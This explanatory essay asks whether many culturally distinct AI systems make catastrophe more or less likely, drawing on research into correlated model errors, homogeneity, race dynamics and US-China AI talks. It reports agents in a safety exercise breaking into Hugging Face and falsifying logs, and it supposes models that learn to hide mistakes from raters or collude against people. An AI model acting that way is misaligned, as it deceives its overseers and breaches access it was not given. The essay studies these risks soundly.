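If many countries and communities ran their own AI systems, the variety would affect safety as well as culture. Suppose five AI systems each have a 5% chance of a grave failure, and they fail independently of one another. If disaster happens only when all five fail, its probability is 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003%. If any single failure is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If everyone relies on one shared system, the probability is 5% in both cases.

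Having many different AI systems could make catastrophe less likely if all of them would have to fail to cause it, but more likely if one failure would be enough. Companies that make DNA to order could have five systems check every order and reject it if any of them flags it, so a dangerous order would get through only if all five missed it. But if five laboratories each hold a model that can design a dangerous virus, a thief needs to find only one with poor security.

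Real systems are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that something, such as a flaw in software they share, makes all five systems fail together, and the rest of each system's 5% chance of failure comes from its own separate faults.

| Disaster happens if | Five independent systems | Five systems with a shared 2% cause | One shared system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the systems fail | 0.00003% | 2% | 5% |
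| At least one system fails | 23% | 16% | 5% |

The shared cause makes the first kind of disaster about 64,000 times as likely. It makes the second kind less likely, because when systems fail together, there are more occasions when none fails.

### Monoculture and lock-in

In a monoculture, many people rely on the same or very similar systems, so failures coincide. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock. In its model, competing firms rank job applicants with either a shared algorithm or their own less accurate evaluators. Each firm can be better off using the algorithm, yet together the firms may hire worse people than if each had judged separately, because nobody gives a second opinion on an applicant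 whom the algorithm underrates.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines how people may be rejected everywhere for the same reason when AI systems share components. In its tests, sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, while sharing a large base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. The tests don't show that cultural adaptation affects how uniform outcomes are.

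Some economic work is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds how much welfare a hiring market can lose to monoculture and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare in such markets. But the total loss can be small even if a person whom every firm rejects loses a lot, and a bad hire is much easier to correct than a released virus.

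Lock-in is a slower danger. If one system advised most governments, courts and schools, and its values were mistaken, people might lose the ability to notice or correct the mistake. For example, an adviser based on the respectable opinion of 1700 would have defended slavery. With several systems, people can compare answers and move away from a bad one, which is one reason Leibo and colleagues want authority over AI spread widely. This works only if the systems differ in their values and users can switch between them. If five governments each imposed a different system on their own citizens, the world would have variety, but each country would still be locked into one set of values.

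### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. They agreed 60% of the time on average. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

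The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would mislead people too. Still, the pattern has practical effects. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly picked language model to choose, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been weak, and accurate models would rightly agree to reject them.

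The results on grading matter more for safety, since laboratories use models to check other models. A model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

Studies of other kinds of work find similar overlaps in models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

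Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested independence most directly. They had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, independence predicts this many shared failures:

E = Fᵢ × Fⱼ / T

If programs failed independently, two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests would share about one failure. The programs tested shared far more. Letting five programs written by different models vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independence would have brought. When one model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%. Using different models therefore helped, but the programs still tended to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson had earlier found the same tendency in programs written separately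 by people, so some of the overlap comes from the problems themselves.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that the errors of most models were highly correlated (0.90 on average), but those of the two best, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12. In the forecasting study, models from the same two families had a correlation of 0.74. Two models can apparently be nearly independent on one kind of task and strongly correlated on another, so any claim that models are independent has to be about a specific task.

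*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends that people who combine models consider how differently the models fail as well as how accurate they are. It also shows that when errors have a common source, adding more models eventually stops helping.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer, but different models can still respond alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The researchers also converted answers to 100 open-ended requests into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measured how closely the lists pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71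 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from China, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these scores lack a proper comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so even a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time have a similarity of about 0.7. Some of the effect remained after they allowed for this, since the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They also pointed out that Jiang and colleagues had not collected human answers, and that people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

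Two later studies compared models with people. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) used 390 requests in 13 languages. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.66 for answers from different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. The human sample was small, with about three answers per request.

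In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for single words instead of using similarity scores. When asked to name a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, while 31% of American students in a study from around 2004 named it first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. A broader group of people would probably have varied more than the students did.

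Language models may have stopped becoming more alike. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models using 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style. The models' answers were similar in meaning but differed in wording. Between 2024 and 2026, individual models became more repetitive, but the differences between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly.

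These studies are only indirect evidence about catastrophe, since stale metaphors aren't dangerous. They matter more if officials in many countries ask different chatbots what to do in the same emergency and get the same advice in different words.

### How variety can raise the risk

A race between developers can raise each system's risk above the 5% in the example. "Racing to the precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s.

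Suppose team A has a capability of 1.0, team B has 0.8, and both choose a safety level of 0.9. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so A wins by 0.1 to −0.1, and the chance of disaster is 10%. B can win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.7, which raises the chance of disaster to over 30%. A can foresee this and may lower its own level first.

In this model, adding teams can increase the danger. So can enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Cultural differences could therefore do harm, because a government that finds another country's values abhorrent has more reason to cut corners to beat it. However, the model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything. If several developers stay nearly level for years and customers punish accidents, caution may benefit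 the developers.

Variety also gives more people the power to make a mistake that affects everyone. Suppose five laboratories each consider whether it is safe to publish the weights of a powerful model. Four decide against it, but the most optimistic one publishes, and nobody can take the weights back. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise from honest errors of judgment even when everyone means well.

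Average risk doesn't show how much of the danger comes from one careless actor. If four laboratories each have a 1% chance of a grave failure and a fifth has a 21% chance, the average is 5%, and the chance of at least one failure is about 24%. Without the fifth laboratory, the chance of at least one failure would be just under 4%.

Other failures arise between systems that each work as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Of the three, miscoordination is the most likely to come from localization. For example, if one self-driving car was trained where drivers pull over to the left for an ambulance and another where they pull to the right, the two could block the road together, even though each would pass its own country's driving test. In a conflict, systems pursue incompatible goals, for example on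 behalf of rival armies. In collusion, they cooperate against people's interests, as in the paper's example of pricing software at German petrol stations.

Variety might make collusion harder, since copies of one model can probably predict one another better than different models can. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents, all built with one developer's models (OpenAI's), broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

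### Does cultural difference separate failures?

Cultural differences between AI systems make catastrophe less likely only if they change whatever causes the failure. American and Chinese laboratories work under very different governments, yet Parikh found their models about equally conventional. He scored each model by how unusual its answers were among all the models' answers, where each extra bit means an answer was half as likely. The American models averaged 1.54 bits and the Chinese models 1.59. He asked only in English, so the test could have missed differences that appear in Chinese. But *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) found that models from different families also interpreted proverbs alike, and that changing the language of the question made little difference.

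The Basque exception may come partly from the models' weak command of the language. Basque is one of the languages that the models in Davey and colleagues' study translated into worst. Across languages, the better a model handled a language, the more repetitive it was compared with people. The variety in Basque could therefore shrink as the models improve. Tuning a model to a culture can also narrow its answers.

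Local knowledge seems more likely to make models' mistakes differ. The models that chose the same wrong answers about Colombian law may all have lacked Colombian legal texts in their training data, and a model trained on Colombian court decisions would be less likely to repeat their mistakes. Different values could help too. An assistant that puts family duties first and one that puts individual choice first would probably not give the woman with the job offer the same bad advice.

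Many of the failures that safety researchers fear most have causes other than a lack of cultural diversity. If training on human ratings teaches models to hide their mistakes from raters, it could do so with Korean raters as well as American ones. A flaw in Nvidia's software could affect the Swiss, Singaporean and Indian models because they share a supplier.

Researchers could test this by applying Nogueira and colleagues' formula to localized models. If a Korean and a Brazilian model each failed 40 of 400 safety tests, independence would predict four shared failures. Thirty shared failures would suggest a common cause, though some tests may be harder for every model. Adding a second pair of models that shared a culture but used different learning methods would make the comparison more useful, because it would help show whether culture or learning method mattered more. None of the studies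 described here makes this comparison.

Strict technodiversity, which means using different learning methods and hardware, would probably do the most to keep AI systems from failing together. But engineers would have less experience with each unusual system. If that raised each system's chance of failure from 5% to 10%, and failures were independent, the chance of all five failing would still be only 0.001%, but the chance of at least one failing would rise to 41%. The families' cooperative avoids this trade-off to a small extent, since a chatbot that stays out of family decisions can do little damage there.

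### Do shared safety rules need shared values?

When one failure is enough to cause a disaster, having many different AI systems is safer if every developer follows some minimum rules. The United States and China took a small step in that direction in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. They agreed to hold talks by November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

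The two governments used different names for the subject of their talks. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are otherwise nearly the same. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump said Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", without adopting it.

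In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a new US-China dialogue on AI had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also wants to keep human judgment "firmly in command of this technology".

This supports the view that shared rules can rest on shared interests. Neither government wants an AI agent to accidentally shut down a hospital, whatever its views on democracy or harmony. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the channel would probably focus on incidents like this that cause serious physical or economic harm. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 for similar reasons.

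People who think that safety rules need shared values can reply that the United States and China haven't started the hard part, because the published texts don't define an incident. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. A case involving a hospital would be easy to classify, but a chatbot that helped people organize a protest might count as an incident in Beijing and as ordinary speech in Washington. The two governments could leave such cases off the list, which would keep the agreement workable but narrow.

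A hotline also requires no sacrifice, but a rule that delayed a powerful model would require one. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the US and China can agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. That obstacle comes more from rivalry than from culture, and two American companies with identical values would face it too. Shared values could still help by lowering enmity, in the race model's sense. But for a rule that required sacrifice, each side would mainly need a way to check that the other was complying.

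Sharing tests also has a drawback, because if both countries used the same test before release, a dangerous model that passed it in one would pass in the other. The countries would probably gain more by agreeing on which results should stop a release and then testing each model separately, with different methods and people.
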